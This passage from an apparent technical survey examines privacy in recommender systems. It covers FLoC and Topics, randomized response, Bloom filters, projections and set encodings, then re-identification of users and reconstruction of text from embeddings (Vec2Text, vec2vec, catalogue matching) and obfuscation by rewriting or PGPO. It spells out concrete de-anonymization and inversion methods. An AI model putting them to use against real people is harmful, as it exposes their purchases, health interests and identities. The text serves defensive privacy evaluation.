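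An attacker can use these matches to create fake users. The server receives only SimHashes, so it cannot distinguish a fake user from a real one. When enough fakes join the target's cohort, the server splits it, and the target's new cohort number reveals another bit of the hash. Repeating this can leave the target in a cohort of 2,000 where almost all the other users are fake.

In another attack, the researchers tried to guess the target's history from its hash. Browsing records are hard to obtain, so they used film histories from MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings. They trained a neural network to generate plausible histories and kept the part of each one that matched the target's hash. On average, 12 percent of the films in the result were also in the target's history, compared with 1 percent for random guesses. In about 28 percent of cases, the attack recovered more than a tenth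 of the target's films.

Most of that success came from knowing what people tend to watch. The generated histories already shared 9 percent of their films with the target's before the attacker used the hash. The test also covered only five target histories, so it is weaker evidence against FLoC than the fake users or the unique sequences.

### Why similarity and group size guarantee nothing

An attacker can use a similarity-preserving hash to compare a target with any candidate history. The hash is also deterministic. If visiting one more site flips a bit, the original hash has probability 1 without the visit and probability 0 with it, and no finite epsilon can bound that ratio.

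Turati and colleagues used this argument to refute a published proof of differential privacy for the MinHash Hierarchy, a system for traffic statistics. Each roadside checkpoint stores the smallest hash values of the vehicles that pass it. With taxi records from Porto, they used the stored values to narrow a driver's route to about 10 percent of the checkpoints on average.

A minimum group size limits how precisely one release can single someone out, but not what several releases reveal together or what the members of a group have in common. If all 2,000 people in a cohort have looked up the same rare disease, the cohort number reveals each person's interest in it.

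### What became of FLoC and Topics

Google dropped FLoC in early 2022 in favour of Topics, in which the browser sorts visited sites into 469 subjects and keeps the user's top five each week. According to Beugin and McDaniel (2024), in *Technical Report*, an advertiser requesting a user's subjects received up to three, one for each of the last three weeks. Each subject had a 95 percent chance of coming from the top five and was otherwise random.

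That is very little noise. A given subject in the top five comes back with probability of about 0.19, compared with about 0.0001 for one outside it. The ratio of roughly 1,800 corresponds to an epsilon of 7.5 for a single week's answer. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) recounts several studies showing that observers could combine answers over time to re-identify people.

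Google retired Topics in October 2025, together with most of its other replacements for cookies. Its announcement, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025), cited low adoption rather than privacy. *Longitudinal Adoption and Deprecation of the Privacy Sandbox Web APIs* (2026) also found that use had stayed limited and uneven. Chrome deprecated the retired features in January 2026 and scheduled their removal for July. Google had already decided in 2024 to leave third-party cookies on by default, and Grib and colleagues found ordinary third-party cookies on 75 percent of websites.

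### Randomized response

The oldest method with a real guarantee comes from surveys. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) traces it to Warner, who proposed it in 1965 so that people could answer embarrassing questions honestly. Each person tells the truth or gives the opposite answer at random, with probabilities

$$\Pr[\text{truth}] = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}, \qquad \Pr[\text{opposite}] = \frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

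The first probability is $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the second, exactly the ratio that differential privacy permits. Anyone who answered "yes" can plausibly deny it.

Researchers can still estimate totals. Zheng, Seeam and colleagues (2025), in *Locally Differentially Private Frequency Estimation via Joint Randomized Response*, give the standard correction. If $n$ people tell the truth with probability $p$ and the opposite with probability $q$, and $I$ of them answer "yes", the estimated true number is

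$$\hat{n} = \frac{I - nq}{p - q}$$

Suppose that 200 of a shop's 10,000 customers bought a pregnancy test, and every customer answers truthfully with probability 0.8. The shop can expect 160 true "yes" answers and 1,960 false ones, and the formula recovers 200 from the total of 2,120. The estimate has a standard error of 67, so the shop learns roughly how many customers bought the test but not which ones.

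A device can apply the same method to a list with a 1 for each product its owner bought and a 0 for every other product. One purchase affects one entry, so flipping each entry with probability $1/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$ gives an item-level guarantee of $\varepsilon$. However, the list has an entry for every product in the catalogue, so a customer who bought ten products from a catalogue of one million has to send one million bits.

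### Noisy Bloom filters

A Bloom filter shortens the list by storing it as a row of bits, all 0 at first. A few hash functions assign each item to positions in the row, and the device adds an item by setting the bits at those positions to 1. *A Validated Privacy-Utility Preserving Recommendation System with Local Differential Privacy* (Rahali, Laurent and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with ten bits and two hash functions. The film preference "Action" sets bits 3 and 6, and "Fantasy" sets bits 2 and 8. An item passes the membership test if all its bits are 1, so a genre with positions 3 and 8 would pass without having been added.

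These accidents do not provide reasonable privacy, according to the earlier studies that Patel, Persiano and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Set Representations*, review. An attacker can simply test every product in the catalogue. A 2012 scheme called BLIP therefore flips bits at random. An item can change as many bits as there are hash functions, so with $t$ functions each bit gets only a share of the privacy budget, and the flip probability rises to

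$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\varepsilon/t}}$$

At $\varepsilon = 3$ with two hash functions, 18 percent of the bits flip. Both bits of a purchased item stay unchanged only 67 percent of the time, so about a third of purchased items fail the test. With one hash function, only 4.7 percent of the bits flip, but any product that shares a position with a purchased one is likely to pass too.

*DPBloomfilter* (Ke, Liang and colleagues, 2025) also applies randomized response to the bits and reports high utility in simulations. Results from recommendation are less encouraging. Rahali and colleagues note that BLIP's recall, the share of relevant results it finds, did not exceed 0.26 at $\varepsilon = 3$.

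### Noisy random projections

Some recipients only need to know how similar two customers are, for example to group them. Kenthapadi, Mironov and colleagues (2012), in *Privacy via the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform*, designed a method for this. They write a customer's attributes as a row $x$ of zeros and ones, multiply it by a random matrix $P$ with $d$ columns, and add normally distributed noise to each of the $d$ resulting numbers:

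$$z = xP + \text{noise}, \qquad \sigma \ge w\,\frac{\sqrt{2\left(\ln\frac{1}{2\delta} + \varepsilon\right)}}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $w$ is the length of the longest row of $P$. Each row of $P$ acts as a random item vector, so $xP$ is a summed set embedding. Adding or removing an item changes the sum by that item's vector, so the noise has to hide a change of length up to $w$. The number of dimensions affects how much noise is needed only if it affects $w$.

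The proof holds for any fixed matrix, so a company could use its own item table as $P$. It would have to scale the noise to the longest item vector. If it had trained the table on customer data, it would also have to protect the table separately.

For item vectors of length 1, with $\varepsilon = 3$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, $\sigma$ is about 1.9. In 300 dimensions, the noise vector has length about 33, while the sum of 36 unrelated items has length 6. This noise is far above the level at which recovering 36 items becomes impossible. Projection alone does not provide this protection, and attackers broke an earlier scheme that published random projections without noise.

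To estimate how many attributes two customers differ in, the recipient computes the squared distance between their noisy vectors and subtracts $2d\sigma^2$, the amount the noise adds on average. The estimate is right on average but very noisy. If two customers differ in 100 items, its standard error is about 180 with 300 dimensions. With 14 dimensions, the best number, it is still 76. For customers who differ in 1,000 items, the lowest standard error is about 240, which may be good enough for rough grouping.

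Kenthapadi and colleagues compared their projection method with randomized response on the full list. Both methods were inaccurate for very similar customers. Projections were better at medium distances, and randomized response was better for customers who had little in common. They also warn against using their method when revealing that someone is close to a particular person would be sensitive.

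### Storing a set as the solution of equations

Patel and colleagues match the accuracy of randomized response without sending a bit for every item in the catalogue. Each item has its own equation, and they choose a list of numbers that satisfies the equations for most of the customer's items. The list satisfies any other item's equation only by chance.

The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, a number system with a fixed number of values. The whole numbers 0 to 4 form one if every result wraps around after 4, so that 3 + 4 = 2. The device then follows these steps:

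1. Drop each item from the set with probability $e^{-\varepsilon}$.
2. Use hash functions to give each remaining item a row of field values and a target value.
3. Find a list $x$ for which every remaining item's row, multiplied by $x$, gives its target. Many lists will do, so fill the free places at random.
4. Release $x$ and the hash functions.

To test an item, the recipient computes its row and target with the same hash functions and checks whether the equation holds.

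For example, take the customer who bought prenatal vitamins, nappies and running shoes, and use the field with five values. This corresponds to $\varepsilon = \ln 4 \approx 1.4$, so the device drops each item with probability 1/4. Suppose it drops the shoes. The vitamins have the row (1, 2, 0) and the target 4, and the nappies have (0, 1, 3) and 2. The equations are

$$x_1 + 2x_2 = 4, \qquad x_2 + 3x_3 = 2$$

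The device picks $x_3 = 1$ at random, which makes $x_2 = 4$ and $x_1 = 1$. It releases (1, 4, 1), and the recipient can test all five products:

| Product | Row | Target | Row times $x$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prenatal vitamins | (1, 2, 0) | 4 | 4 | In the set |
| Nappies | (0, 1, 3) | 2 | 2 | In the set |
| Running shoes | (0, 4, 1) | 0 | 2 | Not in the set (wrong) |
| Energy gels | (3, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | In the set (wrong) |
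| Paperback novel | (0, 2, 2) | 3 | 0 | Not in the set |

The recipient can't tell which two answers are wrong. A product outside the set passes with probability 1/5. A purchased product fails if the device drops it (probability 1/4) and it doesn't then pass by chance (probability 4/5), so it fails with probability 1/4 × 4/5 = 1/5.

The privacy proof compares a set with the same set plus one item. With probability $e^{-\varepsilon}$ the device drops the extra item, and the two cases become identical. Any output is therefore at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely without the item as with it. If the device keeps the item, there is one more equation and one fewer free place, which makes a particular output at most $e^{\varepsilon}+1$ times as likely as before. Combining the two possibilities gives

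$$e^{-\varepsilon} \cdot 1 + (1 - e^{-\varepsilon})(e^{\varepsilon}+1) = e^{\varepsilon}$$

so the bound holds in both directions.

The equations occasionally have no solution, in which case the algorithm outputs the original set. The $\delta$ in the guarantee covers the probability of this. An implementer could output nothing instead, and the same proof would still apply.

### Accuracy, size and tests

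For a set of $k$ items, the error probability and the size are

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}, \qquad \text{size} \approx 1.05\,k\,\varepsilon \log_2 e \ \text{bits}$$

The error is the same for items inside and outside the set. With 100 items and $\varepsilon = 3$, it is 4.7 percent. The encoding would take about 454 bits, but the true size is nearer 475 because a finite field's size must be a power of a prime, and the smallest suitable one is 23. That is 60 bytes, compared with 125,000 for randomized response on a catalogue of one million items. The device can fix $k$ in advance as an upper limit, so that the length doesn't reveal how many items the customer has.

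No differentially private method can be much more accurate. If a test gives the right answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$ whether or not the item is in the set, the definition of differential privacy requires

$$1 - \alpha \le e^{\varepsilon}\alpha + \delta, \quad \text{and therefore} \quad \alpha \ge \frac{1-\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

Patel and colleagues also prove a lower bound on size. For the example, the bound is about 375 bits, so the size can't be reduced much further.

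They encoded sets of 4,096, 65,536 and about a million random strings and compared the method with two earlier methods for private counts, ALP and a private Count Sketch. They gave all three about the same space and rounded the earlier methods' answers to 0 or 1. The new method made far fewer errors than the other two, almost exactly the theoretical minimum. It took longer to test an item, but less than 0.3 milliseconds.

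The experiments did not include a recommender or any real customer data. The smallest set tested was much larger than most purchase histories. A set of 100 items may need more than 5 percent extra space to keep $\delta$ as small as in the tests.

The paper also describes a version with $\delta = 0$, which gives each item its own field value. The small size the paper states for this version seems doubtful, because a field of 23 values has too few for a real catalogue.

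### What an attacker or a model can learn

If someone with no prior knowledge tests the example encoding against all one million products, about 95 of the customer's 100 purchases pass, along with some 47,000 products the customer never bought. Only about one in 500 of the products that pass is a real purchase, so the list is nearly useless for finding out what a stranger bought.

An attacker who already suspects one product is in a much better position. A positive test multiplies the odds that the customer bought it by $e^{\varepsilon}$, which is 20 at $\varepsilon = 3$:

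| Attacker's belief before the test | After a positive test, $\varepsilon = 1$ | After a positive test, $\varepsilon = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 17% |
| 10% | 23% | 69% |
| 50% | 73% | 95% |

An employer who thinks an employee is as likely as not to have bought a pregnancy test would be 95 percent sure of the purchase after finding a match in the released data. If the employer also checks for prenatal vitamins and nappies, each match further raises the odds of a pregnancy.

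The errors are independent from one customer to the next, so a model trained on many customers can correct for them. With a million customers, the randomized response formula estimates the number of buyers of any product with a standard error of about 235. That is accurate enough for a product with 10,000 buyers but useless for one with 100.

Personal recommendations are harder. If a recommender added up the embeddings of all the products that pass, 47,000 unrelated vectors of length 1 would have a sum of length about 217, while 95 unrelated real purchases would contribute less than 10. The method is more useful when there are few items to check. With 1,000 product categories instead of a million products, only about 43 false ones would pass. Patel and colleagues suggest using the apps people have to predict which others they will install, which could work with a limited list of popular apps.

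### Whole sets and repeated releases

All these guarantees are item-level, so the privacy loss for a set of $k$ items can reach $k\varepsilon$, a rule known as group privacy. Swapping one product for another counts as two changes, so its privacy loss can reach $2\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 3$, the bound for a set of 100 items is 300, which is too large to guarantee meaningful privacy.

An attacker who has a named customer's purchase history from another source can easily exploit this weakness to check whether an anonymous encoding belongs to that person. If it does, about 95 of the 100 purchases will pass the test. If it belongs to someone with entirely different purchases, about five will. The attacker can therefore identify the customer almost perfectly, even though the encoding hides single purchases fairly well.

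To bring the total for 100 items down to 3, the device would have to use $\varepsilon = 0.03$ per item. Each test would then have an error probability of 49 percent, little better than chance. No encoding with the same item-level guarantee can be more accurate, because of the lower bound on error.

Rahali and colleagues apply their noise to a customer's whole profile, but their formula for epsilon counts only the bits that a single preference sets. Their accuracy figures are also puzzling, because they report 90 percent success in grouping users at $\varepsilon = 0.8$ but only 80.3 percent at $\varepsilon = 2$, where there is less noise and results should be better.

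Privacy loss also adds up over repeated releases. If a device sends a fresh encoding of the same 100 items each week, an attacker can keep only the products that pass in every release. After three weeks, about 86 real purchases and 107 false ones remain. After five weeks, keeping the products that passed at least four times leaves 98 real purchases and only 24 false ones. Five releases at $\varepsilon = 3$ have a total epsilon of 15 per item, which gives little protection against this attack.

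A device can avoid this by adding the noise once, storing the result and sending the same copy every time. RAPPOR, which Google built into Chrome to collect browsing statistics, stores a noisy answer in this way, and Rahali and colleagues adapt it to user preferences. But an unchanging encoding can serve as an identifier, like a cookie, so both systems add fresh noise to the stored copy before each release. An observer can still recover the stored copy by averaging enough releases. That copy hides individual preferences but may be distinctive enough to track the person. When the customer buys something new, the device has to encode the set again, which uses more of the privacy budget.

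## Identifying items and users from text-based embeddings, and obfuscating the text

An outsider can often identify a product from an embedding of its description. The outsider collects titles or descriptions of likely products, embeds them with the same language model and looks for the closest vectors. If a company stores each customer's history as a list of such vectors, this search can reveal the products in it. Rewriting the descriptions before embedding them makes the search harder but doesn't prevent it. In some tests, a recommender that used no text did almost as well as one that did.

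### Matching vectors to a public catalogue

Without any training, the attacker can embed some text about every candidate item and rank the candidates by their cosine similarity to the leaked vector. Beková and Alves tested this search on the 10,000 most popular films from MovieLens and the 10,000 most popular books from GoodReads, a book review site.

They repeated it with six encoders (models that turn text into vectors). MiniLM-L6, MiniLM-L3 and a multilingual MiniLM-L12 output 384 numbers per item, while DistilRoBERTa, MPNet-QA and ALBERT-small output 768. The company embedded either a description alone or a title with a description. The attacker had either titles alone or descriptions that gpt-oss-20b, a freely available language model, had written, so the two sides' descriptions came from different sources. With 5,000 candidates, the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) fell in these ranges across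 the six encoders:

| Company's text | Attacker's text | MRR, films | MRR, books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and description | Title | 0.91–0.99 | 0.64–0.90 |
| Title and description | Description | 0.65–0.73 | 0.49–0.86 |
| Description | Title | 0.69–0.88 | 0.34–0.59 |
| Description | Description | 0.61–0.73 | 0.33–0.61 |

Random ranking would score about 0.002. The MRR also limits how often the right answer can have missed first place. If a fraction $p$ of the items comes first, each of the others adds at most 1/2, so

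$$\text{MRR} \le p + \frac{1-p}{2}, \quad \text{and therefore} \quad p \ge 2 \times \text{MRR} - 1$$

An MRR of 0.91 means that at least 82 percent of the films came first, and 0.99 means at least 98 percent.

Titles were enough to identify many films even when the company had embedded only the plots. Beková and Alves suggest this is because plot summaries often mention the title or names that appear in it. Books gave fewer such clues. Vector length had no consistent effect on privacy. MiniLM-L6, with 384 numbers per vector, leaked about as much as DistilRoBERTa, with 768.

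Going from 1,000 to 5,000 candidates lowered these scores by no more than 0.12. Beková and Alves also tested an "open" setting, in which the attacker's list contains items that the company doesn't have. With 3,000 candidates, the scores were almost identical to those in the "closed" setting, where the attacker's list and the company's cover the same items, although they had expected the open setting to be harder. The attack ranks candidates for each vector separately, so only the length of the list matters. An attacker who knows that both lists cover the same items could probably do better by assigning each title to a different vector.

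The results may not hold for every shop. A language model can describe a popular film from its training data, but that data may contain nothing about an obscure spare part. The longest list tested had 5,000 items, and a shop with millions of products has many near-duplicates that would make it harder to rank the correct item first.

### When a public title becomes private

If a company has shared only an item table computed from text, an attacker gains very little by identifying the films in it, because film titles are public and the table describes the catalogue rather than the customers.

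Identifying items from their vectors becomes a privacy risk when the vectors describe a person. Suppose a company gives a partner each customer's viewing history as a list of item vectors, with the customer's name removed. At an MRR of 0.91, the partner could identify at least 41 films in a history of 50 on average, if the customer's films are as easy to identify as those in the test. An attacker who has identified the items in an embedding table can also use the table to decode summed embeddings.

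Removing the customer's name gives little protection, because a few known ratings are often enough to find someone's record. In 2006 Netflix published 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. It told the public that the data contained no customer information that should stay private. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed how little an attacker needs to know to find a subscriber in it:

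| What the attacker knows | Records identified |
|---|---|
| 2 ratings, with dates correct to within 3 days | 68% |
| 8 ratings, 2 of them possibly wrong, with dates correct to within 14 days | 99% |
| 8 ratings of films outside the 500 most popular, 2 of them possibly wrong, without dates | 84% |

Their algorithm scores every record by how well it fits the known ratings and dates. A film that $n$ subscribers have rated gets a weight of $1/\log n$, so an obscure film counts for more than a blockbuster. The algorithm accepts the best record only if its score is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the second best. This lets it report that the target isn't in the data, which matters because Netflix had published only about an eighth of its subscribers' records.

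A short calculation explains why so few ratings are enough. Suppose that every other subscriber's record agrees with at most a tenth of the target's ratings. If the attacker knows $m$ of those ratings, picked at random, another record fits all of them with probability of at most $0.1^m$. The expected number of false matches is then at most

$$480{,}189 \times 0.1^m$$

which is 0.005 for eight ratings. If other records agreed with up to half of the target's ratings, the attacker would need about 26 ratings to be equally safe from false matches. Such close resemblance is rare, and Narayanan and Shmatikov found that most subscribers had nobody similar to them in the data.

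They also compared the data with a few dozen public profiles on the film site IMDb. Two profiles each matched a Netflix record, with scores 28 and 15 standard deviations above the runner-up. They could not confirm the matches with the users, but the matches are very unlikely to be due to chance. One of the records contained opinions, not revealed in the public profile, about political, religious and gay-themed films.

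Narayanan and Shmatikov argued that a release is a privacy problem if it can harm any subscriber, even if most subscribers don't mind who knows which films they watch. They also pointed out that the harm lasts, because once someone has linked a rating history to a real name, any new account that reveals part of the same history can also be linked to that name.

### Re-identifying a user through item vectors

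Beková and Alves adapted this attack to data in which vectors have replaced the film titles. Their attacker has three things:

- a table of ratings by unnamed users, with a text-based vector for each film
- the encoder that produced the vectors
- a few films that the target has rated, with the exact ratings

The attacker embeds a title or description of each known film $j$ and computes its cosine similarity $S_{ij}$ with every film $i$ in the table. Each user $u$ then gets the score

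$$\text{score}(u) = \sum_{(j,\,y)} \ \max_{i:\ r_{u,i} = y} S_{ij}$$

where the sum runs over the known films $j$ and the target's ratings $y$ of them, and $r_{u,i}$ is user $u$'s rating of film $i$. For each known film, the formula finds the most similar film to which the user gave the same rating. If the user never gave that rating, the film adds zero.

Suppose the attacker's colleague mentions giving *Alien* five stars and *Notting Hill* two. One user's five-star film closest to *Alien* has a similarity of 0.85, and their two-star film closest to *Notting Hill* has a similarity of 0.80, for a total score of 1.65. Another user gave five stars to a different space horror film, which has a similarity of 0.60 to *Alien*, and has never given two stars, so their score is 0.60. The attacker would pick the first user and could then identify the rest of that user's films.

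In tests on MovieLens, the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) for finding the right user rose quickly as the number of known ratings grew. The attacker did not need to identify the known films exactly, because a high similarity was enough.

The test assumes that the leak keeps each user's items separate. An attacker with only one pooled vector per user would have to recover the items before computing the score. The attacker also has to know the exact ratings. However, the formula could be improved. It favours people with long histories, who are likely to have rated something similar to almost any film, and it treats blockbusters and obscure films alike. Narayanan and Shmatikov's weights would address the second weakness.

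### Text that isn't in any catalogue

Matching works only if the attacker has a list of candidates. For a customer's search queries or messages to a help desk there is no such list, so an attacker has to reconstruct the text from the vector. The goal is to find the text $x$ whose embedding $\phi(x)$ is most similar to the leaked vector $e$:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x \cos(\phi(x), e)$$

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced Vec2Text, a method for reconstructing text from its embedding. A trained language model makes a first guess at the text from the vector. The attacker embeds that guess, and a second model uses the difference between the two vectors to write a better guess. The attacker repeats this correction up to 50 times.

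Vec2Text recovered 92 percent of Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) exactly from the embeddings of an open encoder called GTR. For an OpenAI encoder, the rate was 61 percent for passages of that length but only 8 percent for passages averaging 81 tokens. A partly wrong reconstruction can still be harmful. The method recovered 89 percent of patients' full names from embeddings of short extracts of clinical notes, though it reconstructed only 26 percent of the extracts exactly.

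In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tried Vec2Text on newer commercial encoders with texts of 60 to 80 characters, about the length of a detailed search query. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47 percent of health-related prompts and 25 percent of general ones, ignoring capitalization. The rates for Mistral's encoder were 32 and 19 percent. They allowed only five rounds of correction, so an attacker who ran more might recover more. Many of the health prompts may have been easy to recover because they shared stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of".

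### When the attacker doesn't know the encoder

All these attacks need access to the right encoder. An attacker can often identify it even if the company keeps its name secret. Beková and Alves trained a small network for each candidate encoder to compress and rebuild that encoder's vectors. The network for the company's real encoder always rebuilt the leaked vectors with the smallest error. Beková and Alves compared only encoders with the same output length, so there were few candidates.

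An attacker may be able to identify a search system's encoder without seeing a vector. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, did this from the documents the system returned. They sent odd queries, including random strings of letters, for which different encoders retrieve different documents. They then ran the same queries on their own copies of the candidate encoders and ruled out each one that returned a different set. The attack requires a public document collection and a list of candidates that includes the right encoder.

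If the encoder is private, an attacker who knows what some of the vectors stand for can translate the rest. The attacker embeds the same items with a public encoder and looks for a matrix $W$ that turns the company's vectors into the public ones. *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (2026) uses the standard least-squares solution for this:

$$W = (E_V^{\top} E_V)^{-1} E_V^{\top} E_A$$

The rows of $E_V$ are the company's vectors for the known items, and the rows of $E_A$ are the attacker's vectors for the same items. Multiplying any other leaked vector by $W$ gives an approximate vector in the public encoder's space, where the attacker can search for matches as before.

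Companies that use a public encoder and then apply one secret rotation to all the vectors have the same weakness. In *SHARD* (2026), Kurilenko recovered such a rotation from about half as many known pairs as the original embedding had dimensions. Searching a reference collection that overlapped with the protected one then ranked the right paragraph first 99.8 percent of the time. Kurilenko's own design uses a different secret rotation for each group of similar vectors, which leaves the attacker with fewer known pairs for each rotation, but even a few pairs give the attacker useful information.

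*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, which translates vectors between two encoders without any known pairs. The method relies on different encoders arranging texts in similar patterns. It trains networks so that the translated vectors are hard to distinguish from real ones, keep their similarities to each other, and return to where they started when translated back. A later method, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations for the same task.

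In tests with five text encoders, the correct vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated vector 82 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the pair of encoders. For patient records, which differed greatly from the training text, this rate ranged from 1 to 100 percent. The method needs many vectors. For one pair of encoders, it was right 81 percent of the time with 50,000 leaked vectors but only 1 percent of the time with 10,000. A large shop's product table would contain enough vectors, but a catalogue of 5,000 films probably would not.

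### Adding noise to the vectors

Morris and colleagues found that a small amount of random noise greatly reduced the quality of Vec2Text's reconstructions while making search results only about 2 percent worse. The attacker in their test had not prepared for noise. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attacker who trains a network to remove the noise before reconstructing the text.

This kind of noise is even less suited to stopping catalogue matching, because the attacker also searches for the nearest vector. If the noise is small enough for the company's search to keep working, the attacker's search will usually work too.

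Kurilenko measured this conflict using noise that satisfies differential privacy. At $\varepsilon = 1$, search quality was at most 0.011 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Search results matched those of Kurilenko's own design in quality only at $\varepsilon = 32{,}768$, which provides no privacy guarantee in practice. At that level, an attacker with the original vectors could match at least 99.5 percent of the noisy vectors to their originals.

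### Rewriting the descriptions

A company can instead change the text before embedding it. Beková and Alves had gpt-oss-20b rewrite the descriptions to keep the general plot but leave out titles, actors, directors, producers and franchise names.

For films, this cut the MRR of an attacker with titles to between 0.06 and 0.17 across all encoders and list sizes. An attacker with descriptions still reached 0.32 to 0.51, because removing names doesn't hide a distinctive story. For example, a film about a shark that terrorizes a seaside resort is easy to recognize without its title. An attacker with descriptions could also still re-identify users effectively.

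The method worked less well for books, where attackers with titles still scored 0.19 to 0.41. When the company had embedded only book descriptions with the multilingual encoder, rewriting them slightly raised the score of an attacker with descriptions, for example from 0.44 to 0.46 with 1,000 candidates. This is an exception to Beková and Alves's conclusion that rewriting consistently lowers the MRR for all six encoders.

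Rewriting the film descriptions made a recommendation model less accurate at predicting ratings and worse at ranking films. The model predicted each rating from the film's text embedding and a learned vector for the user.

### Replacing phrases but keeping their relations

Rewriting descriptions without changing their meaning also preserves clues for an attacker. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *PGPO* that a recommender needs the similarities between items, not the meaning of their descriptions. Their method, prototype-guided progressive obfuscation, replaces each descriptive phrase with an unrelated one and tries to keep the similarities between phrases. For example, it might change "alien monster" to "frontier outlaw" and "space horror" to "desert western", so that the two phrases remain related.

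The method has three steps:

1. Find the 5,000 phrases that are most similar to many others, called prototypes.
2. Train a language model to write replacements for the prototypes.
3. Use the model to replace all other phrases, showing it the replacements already chosen for similar phrases as examples.

During training, the model proposes several replacements for a phrase and learns to favour those with the highest total reward. For an original phrase $x$ and a replacement $z$, with embeddings $e(x)$ and $e(z)$, the three rewards are

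$$R_{\text{dis}} = 1 - \cos(e(x), e(z))$$

$$R_{\text{str}} = \rho \left(1 - \frac{D_W}{0.5}\right)$$

$$R_{\text{con}} = e^{-\left|d_z/d_x \,-\, 1\right|}$$

The dissimilarity reward $R_{\text{dis}}$ is high when the replacement is far from the original. The structure reward $R_{\text{str}}$ compares the original's similarities to related phrases with the replacement's similarities to those phrases' replacements. $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the two sets of similarities, and $D_W$ measures how far apart their distributions are. The constraint reward $R_{\text{con}}$ keeps the replacement in the same category, such as actors or plot themes. It is highest when the original's distance from the category's centre, $d_x$, equals the replacement's distance, $d_z$. In the main tests, the structure reward had twice the weight of each of the others.

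Lin and colleagues tested the method on MovieLens and Amazon book data, using phrases that a language model generated from the titles. They used Vec2Text to recover the phrases from the item embeddings. The attack's F1 score fell from 0.272 with the original text to 0.072 with PGPO on MovieLens, and from 0.183 to 0.093 on the book data.

Four simpler obfuscation methods protected the phrases about equally well, with F1 scores of 0.065 to 0.094 on MovieLens. The researchers adjusted every method to move the embeddings by about the same amount so that the comparison would be fair. PGPO was meant to preserve relations better than the other methods, and it did. But the rank correlation between similarities before and after replacement was only 0.20 on MovieLens and 0.18 on the book data, where 1 would mean an unchanged order.

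### Testing PGPO against a better-informed attacker

Lin and colleagues also ran a white-box test, in which the attacker has the trained model, its instructions and the full list of original phrases. For each replacement, the attacker considers 51 candidates, the original and 50 others, and computes how likely the model is to turn each one into that replacement. The original ranked as most likely 26 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for guessing. They estimated that a replacement revealed 4.0 of the 5.7 bits needed to identify the original.

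Preserving relations made the attack easier. Training the model without the structure reward lowered the attacker's success rate to 20 percent, while training it without the dissimilarity reward raised the rate to 89 percent.

The researchers prove an upper limit on the success of any attack, but it gives little reassurance here. For $n$ equally likely candidates and $I$ bits of leaked information, the limit is

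$$\frac{I + 1}{\log_2 n}$$

With 51 candidates and their own estimate of 4.0 bits, the limit would allow an attacker to succeed up to 88 percent of the time.

A real attacker could also use evidence that the test left out. The attacker in the test did not have the examples that the model saw when it chose each replacement. The test also considered only one phrase at a time. Each film has several phrases, so an attacker choosing between whole films could combine even weak clues from all of them.

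If every occurrence of a phrase gets the same replacement, as in PGPO, the obfuscated text resembles a substitution cipher. An actor's replacement appears in as many films as the actor did, and next to the replacements for the same co-stars. *A Novel Semantic Manifold Alignment Attack against Embedding-to-Embedding Obfuscation in Privacy-Preserving LLMs* (2026) exploits similar preserved patterns in another kind of obfuscation, using methods that align the vocabularies of two languages without a dictionary. Its reconstructions scored between 55 and 87 out of 100 for overlap with the original text, depending on how the attacker built the word vectors. Nobody appears to have tried this attack on PGPO, and a company should test it before relying on PGPO.

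### How much the text is worth

Lin and colleagues report that PGPO preserves nearly all of the benefit of the original text for recommendation. On MovieLens, however, there was very little benefit to preserve. They measured the hit rate, the share of test cases in which the user's next film was among the top ten recommendations. With SASRec, a model that predicts the next film from the order of earlier ones, the results were:

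| Text given to the recommender | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1114 |
| Original phrases | 0.1129 |
| PGPO replacements | 0.1133 |

Using the original text added 15 hits per 10,000 recommendations, a 1.3 percent improvement over using no text. PGPO scored slightly higher than the original text, but the difference is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. One of the simpler obfuscation methods scored 0.1085, worse than using no text.

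The results were similar elsewhere. Text improved SASRec's hit rate on the book data by 1.9 percent, from 0.1809 to 0.1843. It improved LightGCN, which learns from the network of users and items, by 2.9 percent on MovieLens.

These tests therefore provide little evidence about the trade-off between privacy and usefulness. When a recommender barely uses the text, an obfuscation method can destroy most of the information in it and still appear to preserve accuracy. For SASRec on MovieLens, the company could remove the leak through text embeddings by leaving out the text entirely, and would lose about 1 percent of its hits. In Beková and Alves's test, every prediction depended on the text embedding, and obfuscation did reduce accuracy.

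A company should compare how well its recommender performs with and without text before obfuscating the text. It should run this comparison separately for new products, because they have no purchase history and the recommender may have only their descriptions to use.

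## Measuring what a user's purchases and embedding reveal about traits

A user embedding may reveal a customer's gender or age even to someone who cannot recover a single purchase from it. Purchase histories reveal both traits fairly well, and much of this information survives in the embeddings. Illness is harder to predict, and researchers have tried to predict it from purchase lists but rarely from embeddings.

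### How to run the test

An attacker needs embeddings of some people whose trait is known, perhaps because they stated it on a public profile. The test copies such an attack:

1. Collect the embeddings of users whose trait is known.
2. Set aside a fifth of these users, keeping the share of people with the trait the same in both groups.
3. Train a classifier to predict the trait from the embeddings of the other four fifths.
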